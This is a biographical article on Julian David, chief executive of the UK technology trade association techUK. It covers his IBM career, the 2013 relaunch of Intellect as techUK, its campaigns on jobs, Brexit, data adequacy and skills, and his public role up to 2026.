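# Julian David: from IBM executive to chief executive of techUK

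## Retail, IBM and consulting: the career before techUK

Julian David is a British technology executive and the chief executive of techUK, a trade association that represents about 1,100 technology companies to the UK government and the public. techUK still gave him that title in a press release of 7 July 2026. He took charge of the association, then called Intellect, in March 2012 and relaunched it as techUK in November 2013. Before joining it, he worked first in retail, then for 28 years in sales and marketing at the American computer company IBM, and then for a few years as a consultant.

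Most of what is recorded about David's career before techUK comes from short biographies published since 2012 by techUK and by organisations where he has spoken or held board seats. They share whole sentences, so several that agree on a point may all rely on one source. They also disagree in places. World Trade Symposium's *Julian David* and OECD's *Julian David* both wrongly date the relaunch to 2015, in almost identical words. Computer Weekly's 2023 *Executive interview* dates it to November 2013, and the magazine had interviewed him about the relaunch ten years earlier.

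### Retail and IBM

The fullest account is a biography from CSaP, the Centre for Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge. Its only mention of David's retail years is the phrase "an initial spell as a retailer", with no employer or dates. At IBM, he held various sales and marketing jobs and worked with clients in retail, distribution and the public sector, in the UK, in Europe and worldwide. He left in 2009 after 28 years, which implies that he joined in about 1981, give or take a year.

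CSaP credits David with "over 30 years in the technology industry", which was about right when he joined Intellect. techUK's *Julian David OBE* still gives "over thirty years", although its figure of more than 1,100 member companies suggests it was written much later. Counting from 1981, the total in 2026 would be about 45 years.

CSaP and TechTarget's *Julian David* give the same account of his last two posts at IBM, both vice-presidencies. He first covered small and medium business in the UK, Ireland, the Netherlands and Africa, then spent five years covering the public sector in the UK, Ireland and South Africa. Counting back from 2009 puts the start of the public-sector job at about 2004. According to World Trade Symposium, he spent eight years in all as vice president across the two fields. If that is right, he became a vice president around 2001 and held the small-business post for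 about three years.

### Selling to smaller firms

Besides the biographies, two articles quote David in the small-business job. One is a report by the news service ComputerWire, carried by Tech Monitor. The other, which quotes him at greater length, is *IBM expands its drive to support SMEs* by the trade journalist Brian Tinham. (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises, in British usage mostly firms with fewer than 250 staff.) Neither article is dated, but both cover an expansion of IBM's Express range of hardware, software and services, which IBM designed and priced for smaller customers. domain-b's *IBM launches ''express portfolio'' offerings for SMBs* (2004), an Indian report dated 12 June 2004, appears to describe the same expansion. So David was probably still selling to small businesses in mid-2004, and the five years in the public sector fit only if he moved across soon afterwards.

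The articles do not quite match the biographies on David's territory. ComputerWire gave his title as "VP for SMB EMEA", meaning small and medium business across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a far larger territory than CSaP lists. Tinham quotes him on "our EMEA revenue", which fits the larger job, though a manager with only part of the region might well say the same. The reporter may have shortened a longer title, or David may have held both jobs at different times. People's own biographies seldom understate their posts, which is some reason to prefer the narrower version.

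According to Tech Monitor, IBM's worldwide revenue from small and medium customers grew 14% in 2003 to $19.8 billion, or 22% of the company's sales. Hewlett-Packard was still ahead, with $21 billion from such customers in its 2002 financial year. IBM counted any company with fewer than 1,000 employees as small or medium, so some of David's customers were several times the size of an SME in the usual British sense.

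"Mid market manufacturers don't want cut price versions of big corporate systems," David told Tinham. They wanted systems that were easy to install and run, he said, and they looked at the total cost of owning a machine as well as its price. A smaller company might have only one server, so IBM had built self-diagnosis and security features into its new Express servers to let one machine do the whole job.

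Much of the rest concerned virtualisation, which is software that makes one computer behave like several. David's example was a manufacturer running its accounts, engineering design programs and factory operations on a single system, each under the operating system it needed. He advised customers to consolidate their machines first, then to consider blade servers (thin modules that slot into a shared frame, letting a company add computing power piece by piece). After that they could try grid computing, which pools the idle capacity of many machines. This is sales talk, as is his claim to Tinham that IBM was cheaper than Sun and HP. As evidence, it confirms his post and gives some idea of what he spent his days explaining.

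IBM made the vast majority of its small-business sales through 90,000 resellers, independent firms that combined IBM's products with other suppliers' and installed them. David told ComputerWire that these partners would remain crucial, because small businesses like to buy from other small businesses that understand their point of view. He cited research by IBM and the accounting-software company Sage, which found that more than 70% of small and medium businesses bought their IT from a supplier within 50 kilometres of their offices. As a vice president in this part of IBM, David depended on many small technology firms years before he went to work for such firms.

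### The public-sector post

The public-sector job ran from about 2004 to 2009. World Trade Symposium lists its areas as central and local government, healthcare, education, and defence and public safety. IBM also grouped the UK and Ireland with South Africa in another line of business. ExCo Leadership's *David Stokes*, a profile of a former head of IBM in the UK and Ireland, mentions the three countries together as one of the territories where Stokes ran that business.

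The head of public-sector sales at a large supplier is responsible for revenue from government customers. The job involves choosing which contracts to bid for, running the teams that write the bids, and maintaining relations with senior officials between contracts. Much of the work is also internal, since a company that sells the same products to banks and supermarkets has to adapt them for a council or a hospital. ExCo Leadership's *Sreeram Visvanathan Mentor Bio* (2024) describes the worldwide post at IBM in similar terms. Visvanathan set the strategy for the sector, matched IBM's products to its needs, and worked with managers in many countries to increase sales. David's post covered three countries, so he presumably had less say over strategy and worked more with individual customers.

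IBM's undated brochure *A selection of success stories for Central and Local Government* gives an idea of what the company was selling. Its examples include online portals that give the public information and save staff time, and linked databases that let an agency remove duplicate records. It also emphasises shrinking budgets. A pitch to councils in LocalGov's *Enterprise Architecture for Local Government* (2009) ties IBM's services to two government programmes: the Gershon review, a 2004 study of public sector efficiency, and Transformational Government, a 2005 strategy for redesigning public services around IT. Those dates fall almost exactly within David's time in the post, so he was selling technology to departments and councils while ministers were telling them to use it to save money.

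How well he did is hard to tell. The biographies name no contract, no customer and no sales figure from those five years.

### Consulting, 2009 to 2012

David left IBM in 2009 and spent the next two to three years as a consultant. According to CSaP, he first worked with technology companies "large and small" and later concentrated on SMEs, helping them establish operations in the UK, mainly in local government and health. The shorter biographies from techUK and in DIGITALEUROPE's *Executive Board* mention only "tech SMEs", which probably overstates how much of his work was with small firms. It is also unclear whether the SMEs were foreign companies entering the British market or young British ones finding their first customers, since "establish successful operations in the UK" could describe either.

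The choice of markets is easier to understand. Councils and health bodies buy through formal tenders, which tend to favour bidders with long records of public contracts and staff who know the paperwork. Small companies usually have neither. David had covered local government and healthcare, among other fields, at IBM, so he knew these buyers from working for one of the largest bidders. His clients were presumably paying in good part for that knowledge, though none has left an account of it.

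### Intellect and the March 2012 appointment

A trade association represents the shared interests of companies in one industry, which fund it mostly through membership fees. Competitors pay for one because a new tax or a change in procurement rules affects them all, and because ministers are more inclined to listen to an industry than to a single firm with an obvious stake. Small companies also join because few of them can afford staff to deal with government. However, an association can push hard only for what most of its members agree on.

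The Federation of Electronic Industries and the Computing Services and Software Association merged to form Intellect. Coultard (2003), in *Frank Coultard column*, dates the launch to 16 May without giving the year, but the events around it suggest 2002. Intellect had more than 1,000 corporate members. It said its industry accounted for around 10% of UK GDP, more than 1.1 million highly skilled jobs and over £34 billion a year in exports. These were the association's own figures, and it had an incentive to choose large ones.

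The case for the merger was that computing, telecommunications and electronics had become one industry and needed one association to represent it. John Higgins, who had led the software association and became Intellect's chief executive, remarked that trade associations often represent their industry as it was ten years before. Intellect was almost ten years old when David took it over. It may have been smaller by then, since Computer Weekly puts the membership at the end of 2013 at more than 800 companies, though the association may instead have changed how it counted members.

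Accounts differ on what members got for their money. Electronicstalk's *EMS industry gains new voice* (2004), a news release from Intellect, lists shaping markets and providing business services among the association's aims, as well as influencing government policy. The chairman of a neighbouring electronics association, quoted in New Electronics, called it only "a lobbying organisation". Coultard, who ran Intellect's components and manufacturing section, writes in his column largely about less visible work: forums where printed circuit board makers talked candidly about a bad market, and briefings on technical subjects such as lead-free manufacturing.

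Higgins led Intellect for nine years. MLex's *Digitaleurope Statement* (2011) records the announcement on 22 September 2011 that he would become director general of DIGITALEUROPE, the European association of digital technology companies and national trade bodies. He started in November (eSkills for Jobs, *John Higgins*), about four months before his successor took over at Intellect.

David succeeded Higgins as director general, Intellect's title for its chief executive, in March 2012. CSaP, TechTarget and Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2018* (2018) all give that month. None of them gives reasons for the choice, but his career suggests some. Intellect had to speak for both very large and very small suppliers, and David had worked for both. It also spent much of its effort on government, which had been his customer for five years. His biographies mention no experience of running a trade association.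 Higgins had several years of it when he took the job, having led the software association after returning to the UK in 1998, according to Encompass' *John Higgins*.

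## The relaunch of Intellect as techUK and its growth, 2013 to 2022

David took over Intellect in March 2012 with instructions to closely examine the association's position and whether it was serving its industry in the right way, according to *New name, new outlook*, Pitcher's interview for New Electronics at the time of the relaunch. Pitcher wrote that people often saw Intellect as slow to react and inward-looking, "a typical member's club". David said, more gently, that members valued the association's work, but the technology sector had become larger and more varied, and Intellect had poor connections to parts of it.

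He was blunter in about 2022, when he told the news site TechBlast that Intellect had been "a little bit old-fashioned" and had done a lot of "convening and commentary" without promoting solutions. He also said that the idea of transforming a trade association had attracted him to the job. Chief executives tend to criticise what they replaced, but Pitcher's description from 2013 is no more favourable.

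Intellect took the name techUK on 6 or 7 November 2013. Computer Weekly's *Intellect relaunches as TechUK and targets 500,000 new UK IT jobs* is listed under 6 November in the magazine's archive, and UKTN's *Tech trade body relaunches to connect clusters across Britain* (2013) is dated 7 November. Each describes the launch as happening that day, which rules out the 2015 date in some biographies.

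### A wider remit

David wanted techUK to represent the whole sector "from chips to clicks", meaning everyone from component makers to internet companies, rather than just its members, as Intellect had done. techUK had only about 800 member companies. David told Computer Weekly that recent research had identified about a quarter of a million technology firms in the UK, twice as many as the government had realised. By that count, roughly one firm in 300 was a member.

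The claim looks much stronger when measured by jobs. In 2014 techUK's deputy head told a House of Lords committee that the group's members employed 500,000 people in the UK, according to the UK Parliament transcript. That is more than a third of the 1.3 million people that Vince Cable, then business secretary, said the industry employed when he spoke at the launch.

David accepted that many firms would never join, and planned to reach them through looser networks. The first was the Electronics Technology Network, a group of small companies. techUK also had links with Cambridge Wireless, which brought together about 400 companies. He told Pitcher that techUK's large members had many small firms in their supply chains, but that government contracts made it difficult to involve both. Changing this, he said, was "the techUK proposition".

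The association launched four campaigns, most of them with a number attached:

- **Exports.** With UK Trade and Investment, the government's export agency, techUK would help 1,000 technology companies to start exporting. David gave Pitcher a deadline of two years.
- **Radio spectrum.** A new UK Spectrum Policy Forum would bring together about 70 interested parties to work out what the industry needed from the airwaves. The aim, according to Silicon UK's *Vince Cable Launches techUK Campaign for 500k More British Tech Jobs*, was to avoid a repeat of the delays to 4G, when mobile operators squabbled over access.
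- **Cyber crime.** A group under James Brokenshire, the security minister, would look for ways to make software and other products harder to attack. David said that about a third of small businesses did not trade online because they feared crime.
- **Coding.** techUK would help Code Club, a network of volunteer-run programming clubs, into 25% of primary schools by 2015. Code Club was then in about 1,500 of 21,000 schools, or 7%, so it would have to more than triple in about two years.

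Three of the four needed a minister, an agency or a regulator to take part. The UK had no technology ministry in 2013, but techUK still hoped to get the government to pay attention to technology. Cable offered a place in his industrial strategy, under which ministers and companies would decide together where the state could help an industry grow. David wanted longer-term policy in return, because companies could not plan investments around rules that might change within a few years.

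An association that runs programmes with government officials has less freedom to criticise them. Even at the launch, techUK's deputy chief executive assured Silicon UK that the spectrum campaign implied no criticism of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

### The 500,000 jobs

The headline promise was to help create more than 500,000 technology jobs by 2020. UKTN put the number at 545,000. David was more ambitious when Pitcher asked what he hoped to have achieved in five years, by late 2018. He answered "at least another 500,000 jobs".

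According to techUK figures printed in Computer Weekly's 2023 interview with David, the sector employed 1.3 million people in 2013 and nearly two million ten years later, an increase of almost 700,000. The figures don't show whether the plan met its 2020 target, because they include no total for that year. If employment had grown steadily, it would have risen by a little under 500,000 by the end of 2020, so the plan could have narrowly succeeded or narrowly failed.

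The starting figure is a worse problem because the sources disagree about it. Fulton, in *Intellect rebrands as TechUK, targets half a million UK IT jobs*, reports that techUK hoped to add 545,000 jobs by 2020, growing 7% a year to reach a total of 1.3 million. Cable said at the launch that the industry already employed 1.3 million. Fulton's account fits the growth rate better, since subtracting 545,000 from 1.3 million leaves 755,000, which would reach 1.3 million after eight years at 7%. Adding 545,000 jobs to Cable's 1.3 million would need growth of only about 5% a year. So techUK probably based its target on a narrow count of technology jobs, while Cable used a broader one. If so, comparing 2013 with 2023 doesn't test the original target.

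Other counts vary just as much:

- Silicon UK's report of the launch gives one million technology jobs.
- CIO's *UK technology companies being set up at twice the rate* reports an estimate of over 1.7 million from about a year later, by the Tech Partnership, an employers' skills body. It included more than 650,000 specialists working outside technology companies.
- A techUK statement of October 2021, on the press-release site WiredGov, puts technology jobs at 10% of all UK jobs, which would be over three million.
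- techUK's *Digital Economy*, a current page, gives over 1.7 million, fewer than the association's own figure for 2023.

Depending on which of these one chooses, one could show an increase of 700,000 since the relaunch or no increase. David preferred a broad definition in 2013, telling Computer Weekly that a firm in the construction supply chain should count if its main output was digital.

Even reliable figures would not show that techUK caused the growth, because the sector was already expanding. According to CIO, employers filled more than 71,000 new specialist positions in 2014, when techUK was barely a year old. At that rate, 545,000 jobs would take under eight years, so the market might have come close to the target without any campaign. Crediting techUK with part of the increase would require evidence linking jobs to something it did, such as hiring by the 1,000 new exporters. The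 2023 interview contains no such evidence and does not return to the four campaigns.

### Brexit and the case for data adequacy

techUK polled its members on the EU twice before the referendum of June 2016. In the first poll, which ITPro's *Tech sector wants Britain to be part of a reformed EU* reported in 2015, 71% would vote to stay if David Cameron, the prime minister, negotiated reforms, and another 17% would stay regardless. In early 2016, 70% wanted to remain, 15% wanted to leave and 15% did not know, according to Silicon UK's *Most UK Tech Firms Want To Remain In The EU*.

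These percentages describe fewer companies than some reports suggest. BetaNews' *70 percent of UK tech businesses oppose a Brexit* reports that the 2016 survey had 277 respondents, three-quarters of them from SMEs. Tech Monitor's figure of about 800 members is probably the number techUK approached. In a November 2017 interview for a London School of Economics blog, David told Vieira that 85% had favoured staying. He may have been remembering a different poll, or the 2016 result with the undecided left out, which was 82%. Full Fact's *What do businesses think about the EU referendum?* (2016) cautions that surveys by membership bodies cannot represent business as a whole.

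Opinion varied with members' size. Among those with fewer than ten staff, 59% wanted to remain and 21% wanted to leave, while among those with 250 or more, 82% wanted to remain and 9% wanted to leave. A majority in every size group wanted to remain, so David had fair grounds for saying that he had a mandate to publish the result.

Before the vote, David told Tech Monitor that if the UK left and developed its own approach to security, other Europeans might say "you can't use European data in the UK". He was thinking of the Investigatory Powers Bill, which dealt with state surveillance. EU law limits transfers of personal data to countries outside the bloc. A company can send data to such a country freely only if the European Commission has adopted a data adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Otherwise the company needs another legal basis, usually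 standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards.

This affects far more than software firms. A British payroll company with French clients handles personal data from France, as does a retailer with customers there. "What is banking? It's 0's and 1's, isn't it?" David asked Vieira. According to *Brexit*, a House of Lords committee report of July 2017, three-quarters of the UK's cross-border data flows were with EU countries. Small companies had the most to lose, because large ones were much more likely to have the alternative contracts in place already, as a 2019 notice on WiredGov pointed out. techUK's *UK granted data adequacy by the European Commission* cites an estimate by the New Economics Foundation and the UCL European Institute that going without adequacy could have cost the economy up to £1.6 billion in extra compliance work.

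techUK gave evidence to the Lords inquiry, which recommended seeking adequacy. In November 2017 it published a report with the banking association UK Finance, written by the law firm Dentons, that called for the UK and the EU to recognise each other's rules (WiredGov's *Rapid Action Needed to Safeguard UK & EU Businesses & Consumers* (2017)). A House of Commons committee quoted heavily from that report the following July, according to another notice on WiredGov.

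David told Computer Weekly in 2023 that "the people in charge of doing Brexit" had not understood "the importance of data flows" in the early talks. He named nobody, and he was recalling discussions from several years earlier in which he had an interest. The Lords report partly supports him. The committee was "struck by the lack of detail" on how ministers would keep data flowing without interruption, but the government had said by July 2017 that it wanted this, so someone understood that it mattered. David may have been describing an earlier stage, or ministers who had adopted the aim without understanding what it required.

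On 28 June 2021, two days before the temporary arrangements ran out, the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions, one covering general personal data and the other law enforcement. According to techUK's *EU adopts adequacy decisions for data to flow freely to the UK* (2021), the general decision excluded data transferred for UK immigration control, both decisions would expire after four years unless renewed, and the Commission could suspend them sooner if British law changed too much.

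All 27 member states had voted in favour. The European Parliament, which had no formal say, had asked in May for changes to the drafts, partly because of the UK's bulk access to data (techUK's *Understanding UK-EU data flows, what does data adequacy mean?*). David had predicted a similar objection in 2016. After a six-month extension, the Commission renewed the decisions in December 2025, and they now run until 27 December 2031 (European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025).

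David said in 2021 that data adequacy had been a top priority "since the day after the 2016 referendum". In his statement on the result, which ChannelE2E printed in full in *TechUK CEO Responds to Brexit Vote*, he asked for access to global markets and predictable regulation but did not mention data. Within about a year, techUK was campaigning for adequacy in earnest. Its share of the credit is hard to judge because the Lords committee and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, were also arguing for it.

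### Tech7

When the UK held the G7 presidency in 2021, techUK organised its counterparts abroad into Tech7, a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU. DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech7 call on G7 governments to work towards four objectives* (15 April 2021) credits techUK with initiating the group's joint letter. David sat on DIGITALEUROPE's board, but the association also signed the letter and had no obvious reason to give another association the credit.

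The letter asked governments to put digital business at the centre of trade relations, cooperate on the ethical use of new technologies, use digital tools against climate change, and improve digital literacy (techUK's *Tech7 outline key recommendations for the G7*). Any G7 government could have agreed to these requests without changing its policies, so the letter's effect is hard to judge.

The group was still active in May 2026, when it published another joint statement and David attended its summit in Paris. Ministers came from all the member countries except Japan and the UK, according to techUK (2026).

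### TechSkills

techUK's other new venture of the period trained nobody directly. TechSkills accredits courses: employers define what a digital degree, apprenticeship or training programme should teach, and courses that meet the standard receive a label called Tech Industry Gold. Some sources date its creation to 2020 and others to 2021, because techUK took over an existing body in the first year and renamed it in the second.

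That body was Tech Partnership Degrees, a successor to the Tech Partnership, on whose board David had sat for several years. On 1 July 2020 techUK and Tech Partnership Degrees announced that they would combine (WiredGov's *Tom Lovell named as Managing Director, Tech Partnership Degrees* (2020)). Tech Partnership Degrees became a wholly owned subsidiary of techUK on 1 October, with Tom Lovell as managing director, and kept its own board of employers. It was renamed TechSkills in 2021 (techUK's *Tech Partnership Degrees becomes TechSkills*). By that September it had begun to accredit intensive training programmes as well as degrees (WiredGov's *Tech Industry Gold accreditation extended to training programmes* (2021)).

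The purchase gave techUK practical work on skills to do alongside its lobbying. The work was modest in scale, with about 5,000 people on accredited programmes at the time of the renaming, many of whom must have enrolled before techUK was involved. David had a personal reason to care about routes into the industry, since he had entered it through a government retraining scheme, according to TechBlast. He told the site that an accreditation designed around what employers want could "transform the life chances of a lot of people".

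He was also interim chief executive of TechSkills, according to a biography for a 2022 OECD event and the one from World Trade Symposium, though neither gives dates. He may have filled a gap after Lovell left, or held a post above Lovell's. The job has since passed to Lorna Willis, whom London Tech Week's *Lorna Willis* lists as chief executive.

### Members and staff

The National Audit Office's *Industry perspective on the Government ICT Strategy* (2011) puts Intellect's membership at over 800 in 2011. Intellect claimed 1,000 or more members at its foundation, so if membership did fall, it fell before David arrived. techUK's *Our Team* now lists 104 people. Some dates between 2011 and now are approximate because several of the biographies are undated.

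| Date | Members | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 (as Intellect) | over 800 | not given | National Audit Office |
| November 2013 | about 800 | not given | Computer Weekly |
| Soon after the relaunch | over 800 | 60 | TechTarget |
| 2015 | 880 | not given | ITPro |
| November 2017 | 950 | not given | Vieira |
| July 2020 | over 850 | not given | techUK |
| About 2022 | 860 | 70 | TechBlast |
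| About 2023 | over 1,000 | 90 | DIGITALEUROPE |
| 2026 | over 1,100 | over 100 | techUK |

Membership hardly grew in the first nine years after the relaunch, and most of the lasting growth came after 2022. The 2017 figure of 950 is higher than those before and after it, so either techUK gained and then lost nearly a hundred companies or the 2017 count was too high. The number of SMEs was also flat, at just over 500 in 2013 and about 500 in 2022. It is now above 600, but that figure includes "ScaleUP companies", some of which may be too large to count as SMEs.

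According to techUK, its members' combined UK workforce rose from 500,000 in 2014 to more than 700,000 in 2020, as members grew or larger companies joined. techUK's staff has grown by about two-thirds since the relaunch, faster than its membership. David told TechBlast that he had moved from generalists towards specialists, each working on particular programmes, of which techUK had 21 by then.

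## Outside appointments, the OBE and the years since 2023

As head of techUK, David has also sat on government advisory groups and on the boards of two international technology associations and a south London health body.

| Field | Body | What it does | David's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital policy | Digital Economy Council | Brings ministers and technology companies together to discuss policy | Current |
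| Cyber security | National Cyber Security Advisory Council | Advises on national cyber security | Current |
| Cyber security | Cyber Growth Partnership | Links government and industry to help the UK's cyber security sector grow | Earlier |
| Trade | Strategic Trade Advisory Group | Gives the Department for Business and Trade outside views on trade policy | Current |
| International associations | DIGITALEUROPE | Represents technology companies and national trade bodies in Europe | Executive board earlier, now an advisory board |
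| International associations | WITSA | Brings together national technology associations from around the world | Earlier, as vice president for Europe |
| Health | Health Innovation Network | Helps the NHS in south London adopt new treatments and technology | Current |

The biography on techUK's board page lists his current seats, and the page also names directors who joined in July 2026. An older biography on MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, also lists seats on the Cyber Growth Partnership and WITSA. It mentions the Department for International Trade, which existed only from 2016 to early 2023, so he held those earlier seats at some point in that period. Neither biography says when he took up or left any of the seats.

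David may still hold seats that a short biography omits. techUK says its head of cyber resilience, Jill Broom, provides the industry secretariat for the Cyber Growth Partnership, so techUK is certainly still involved there. His position at DIGITALEUROPE is slightly uncertain. He was once its vice president for national trade associations, and DIGITALEUROPE still lists him on its executive board, but the entry gives membership and staff figures for techUK from about 2023. techUK's newer biography lists him on the advisory board for national trade associations instead, and is more likely to be right. The Health Innovation Network's page on him has even older figures, so techUK's biography is the only recent evidence of his seat there.

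David sits on the three current government groups as techUK's representative, so the seats come with his job. Such groups can't make policy, but a trade association joins them to learn early what officials are considering and to get a chance to object before a minister announces it. The government benefits too, because consulting techUK is easier than consulting hundreds of companies.

### Suspending dealings with the CBI

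In April 2023 David had to decide what to do about the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), one of the UK's largest employers' bodies. The CBI claims to speak for 190,000 businesses. According to Political Quarterly, that number is so high partly because its members include trade associations as well as individual companies.

That spring, allegations of sexual misconduct at the CBI became public. LBC's *Ministers distance themselves from scandal-hit CBI* (2023) reported that by 5 April the Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade had called off ministers' meetings with the organisation. On 11 April the board of the CBI (2023) admitted "serious failings in how we have acted as an organisation". techUK suspended its engagement with the CBI the next day and stopped all joint activities.

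In *An update from our CEO on techUK's relationship with the CBI*, David expressed sympathy for those affected and wrote that it was up to the CBI to prove it could "swiftly reform itself". He added that the break had not affected techUK's operations. He did not say whether techUK was a paying member of the CBI or only worked with it.

techUK moved a week after the ministries and nine days before the CBI's worst day. On 21 April dozens of members had left, and large companies and trade bodies were ending, suspending or reviewing their membership, according to O'Reilly (2023), in *CBI suspends policy and membership activities after exodus*. So David acted fairly early, but the decision probably cost techUK little. Ministers were already refusing to meet the CBI, and an association that spends much of its time talking to ministers had nothing to gain from standing beside it.

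The CBI (2023) responded to the departures by suspending all policy and membership work until an extraordinary general meeting. It had dismissed its director-general, and its president said he would step down early. It resumed its activities in June. After the meeting, the CBI (2023) agreed that it was "critical" to keep trade associations at the heart of its work, which suggests it was worried about losing them.

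Two years later the CBI was back in favour. On 23 June 2025 the UK government (2025) published a joint statement in which seven business groups, including the CBI, backed its industrial strategy. techUK did not sign, but most of the seven represent business in general or small firms, so its absence is weak evidence of a continuing rift. It is unclear whether techUK ever formally ended its suspension.

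### The AI Safety Summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 David attended the AI Safety Summit, the UK government's meeting at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most capable AI models. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes techUK. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the list: 34 technology companies and six others, including trade bodies such as techUK. A few large companies with links to techUK had their own places, among them Samsung, which now has a director on techUK's board. For most techUK members, David was the closest they had to a representative at the summit. techUK had also hosted some of the discussions beforehand, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

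There is no published text of what David said in the sessions. He gave his reflections afterwards in a filmed conversation with Katherine Holden, who led techUK's work on AI. The film appears in techUK's *AI Safety Summit* beside a summary written by the association, which welcomes the agreements but says the test will be whether they lead to "tangible progress" between countries that often disagree.

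In an interview with Computer Weekly soon after the summit, David talked mostly about trust. He said a techUK colleague had watched academics at Cambridge show what they could do with data taken from Facebook, and had asked them whether it was ethical. David connected the episode with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a later scandal over Facebook data, and said that the industry had to start thinking about the ethics of its work. He also cited estimates that 40% or 50% of the workforce lacked the skills they would need as AI spread. He doubted that as many people would be coding in ten years' time, though he expected design and "the human interface" to remain human work.

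These worries are about data and jobs, whereas the summit was mainly about what future models might do. techUK took a similar position in public. In *Beyond the AI Safety Summit*, Holden (2023) praised the government for organising the event, then asked it to address the problems AI was already raising as well as those of frontier models.

### A new government and the January 2025 note

techUK began preparing for the 2024 general election before anyone outside government knew the date. In March it published *Seven Tech Priorities*, a set of recommendations for whichever party won. The prime minister called the election in May, and Labour won it on 4 July.

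The following January David, in *A note from techUK CEO, Julian David*, told members what the association had achieved in 2024. A week earlier the government had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations from a review by Matt Clifford on how the UK could develop and use more AI. David wrote that it reflected priorities techUK had "long championed". A longer summary under his message listed other techUK proposals that, by its account, Labour had taken up:

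- From the March report, ministers had adopted an updated AI strategy, the removal of barriers to digitising public services, and a new model for regulators that recognised their economic importance.
- Labour's manifesto had promised planning reform that specifically named data centres, a Regulatory Innovation Office, better data sharing and changes to the apprenticeship levy, a tax on large employers that pays for training.
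- The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, had included bills on data, cyber security, planning and railways.
- The October Budget had doubled funding for a scheme that helps small manufacturers adopt digital technology, to £16 million, and had clarified how tax relief on capital spending applies to software.

David acknowledged that members were not content. techUK and the research firm Public First had surveyed 250 senior technology decision-makers, who were worried about energy prices, business taxes, interest rates and the burden of regulation.

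Most of the matches on the list are poor evidence that techUK changed anything. For example, any government elected in 2024 would probably have updated the AI strategy, because the technology was moving fast and the previous government had paid it so much attention. Crediting techUK would require evidence that, without its report, the strategy would have come later, been different or not appeared at all.

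Other lobby groups make similar claims. The CBI's review of its work in 2025 lists "wins" on tax, skills, planning, innovation and employment law. When several organisations ask for planning reform and a minister delivers it, each can report a success to its members, even if the minister ignored its lobbying.

Politicians may also influence what an association recommends. An association in regular contact with them learns what they are planning and has reason to recommend things they are likely to accept. Some items on the list were under way well before Labour took office. The data bill replaced one from the previous government. Ministers also promised to continue Project Gigabit, a broadband programme, which required only that they not cancel it. The Railways Bill was included because it was "likely to include" measures such as digital season tickets.

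The list also omits any proposals that ministers turned down, so readers cannot work out how often techUK succeeds. If an association makes enough recommendations, some will become policy whether or not its reports influence ministers.

The narrower items are more convincing. Few people outside the technology industry would press the Treasury on how capital allowances treat software, so techUK may well have contributed to that clarification. It had also complained about a specific failure in how HMRC, the tax authority, handled research tax credits, and the Budget then put money into HMRC's IT. This suggests some influence, but HMRC had ageing systems and plenty of other reasons to ask for the money. Better evidence would have to come from the government, such as an official crediting techUK or a draft that changed after techUK commented on it. There is no such evidence here, which is unsurprising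 in a message to fee-paying members.

David's personal share is harder still to separate out. Antony Walker, his deputy since July 2012, has overall responsibility for techUK's policy work.

### The OBE

About three weeks before David sent the note, the government had made him an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the 2025 New Year Honours. An OBE is a state honour that ranks above an MBE and below a CBE. The Department for Business and Trade's *Top UK business leaders, job creators and Post Office campaigners*, published on 31 December 2024, lists his award as "For services to Technology and to Trade". Sue Daley, techUK's director of technology and innovation, received an OBE in the same list for services to the technology industry.

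The citation gives no details of the services. "Trade" could cover the export campaign of 2013, the long argument over data flows with the EU or his place on the Strategic Trade Advisory Group. The department nominates people in its own fields, drawing on suggestions from its staff and the public, and independent committees led by the Cabinet Office then examine the nominations. The department has not said who put David forward.

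David advised this same department on trade, and techUK lobbied it. The honour is good evidence that people in government valued his work, but much weaker evidence of how well he served techUK's members, who sometimes need their association to challenge the government. The award was not unusual for someone in his position. The heads of TheCityUK, which represents financial services, and of the Cosmetic, Toiletry and Perfumery Association received OBEs in the same list.

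### 2025 and 2026

Much of David's recorded public work in 2025 concerned AI. In February he joined a panel on national AI plans and international cooperation during the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to techUK. In October he spoke at a conference on what the government had achieved since publishing the AI Opportunities Action Plan. techUK's *National AI Policy Summit 2025* reports that he covered investment in infrastructure, AI skills training and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. He also discussed the regulatory and workforce problems that remained.

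Between those two events, David returned to the subject of trade. Before President Trump's state visit in September, he and Jason Oxman, who runs the American technology trade association ITI, called for a UK-US technology pact in *ITI and techUK Joint Statement ahead of President Trump's State Visit*. They wanted the pact to cover AI and quantum technology and lay the foundation for lasting rules on digital trade. They asked the two governments to go "further and faster" in delivering it, which implies that officials were already working on one.

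David has also continued to appear in techUK's routine announcements. He welcomed seven new board members on 2 July 2025 (techUK, 2025) and eight more on 7 July 2026 (techUK, 2026). In nearly identical comments, he looked forward to working with the new board on what technology could do for "people, society, the economy and the planet". A week before the second announcement, he spoke as chief executive about the awards at techUK's annual dinner, which 600 people attended, according to techUK (2026).

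The press release of 7 July 2026 is the newest dated source that names David as chief executive. techUK's board page, which is probably slightly newer, also lists him in that post. It includes the directors who joined that month and describes one board member as due to speak at a conference on 25 November 2026. No announcement of a successor was found as of early December 2026. If he was still in the post then, he had led the association for 14 years and nine months, compared with nine years for Higgins.
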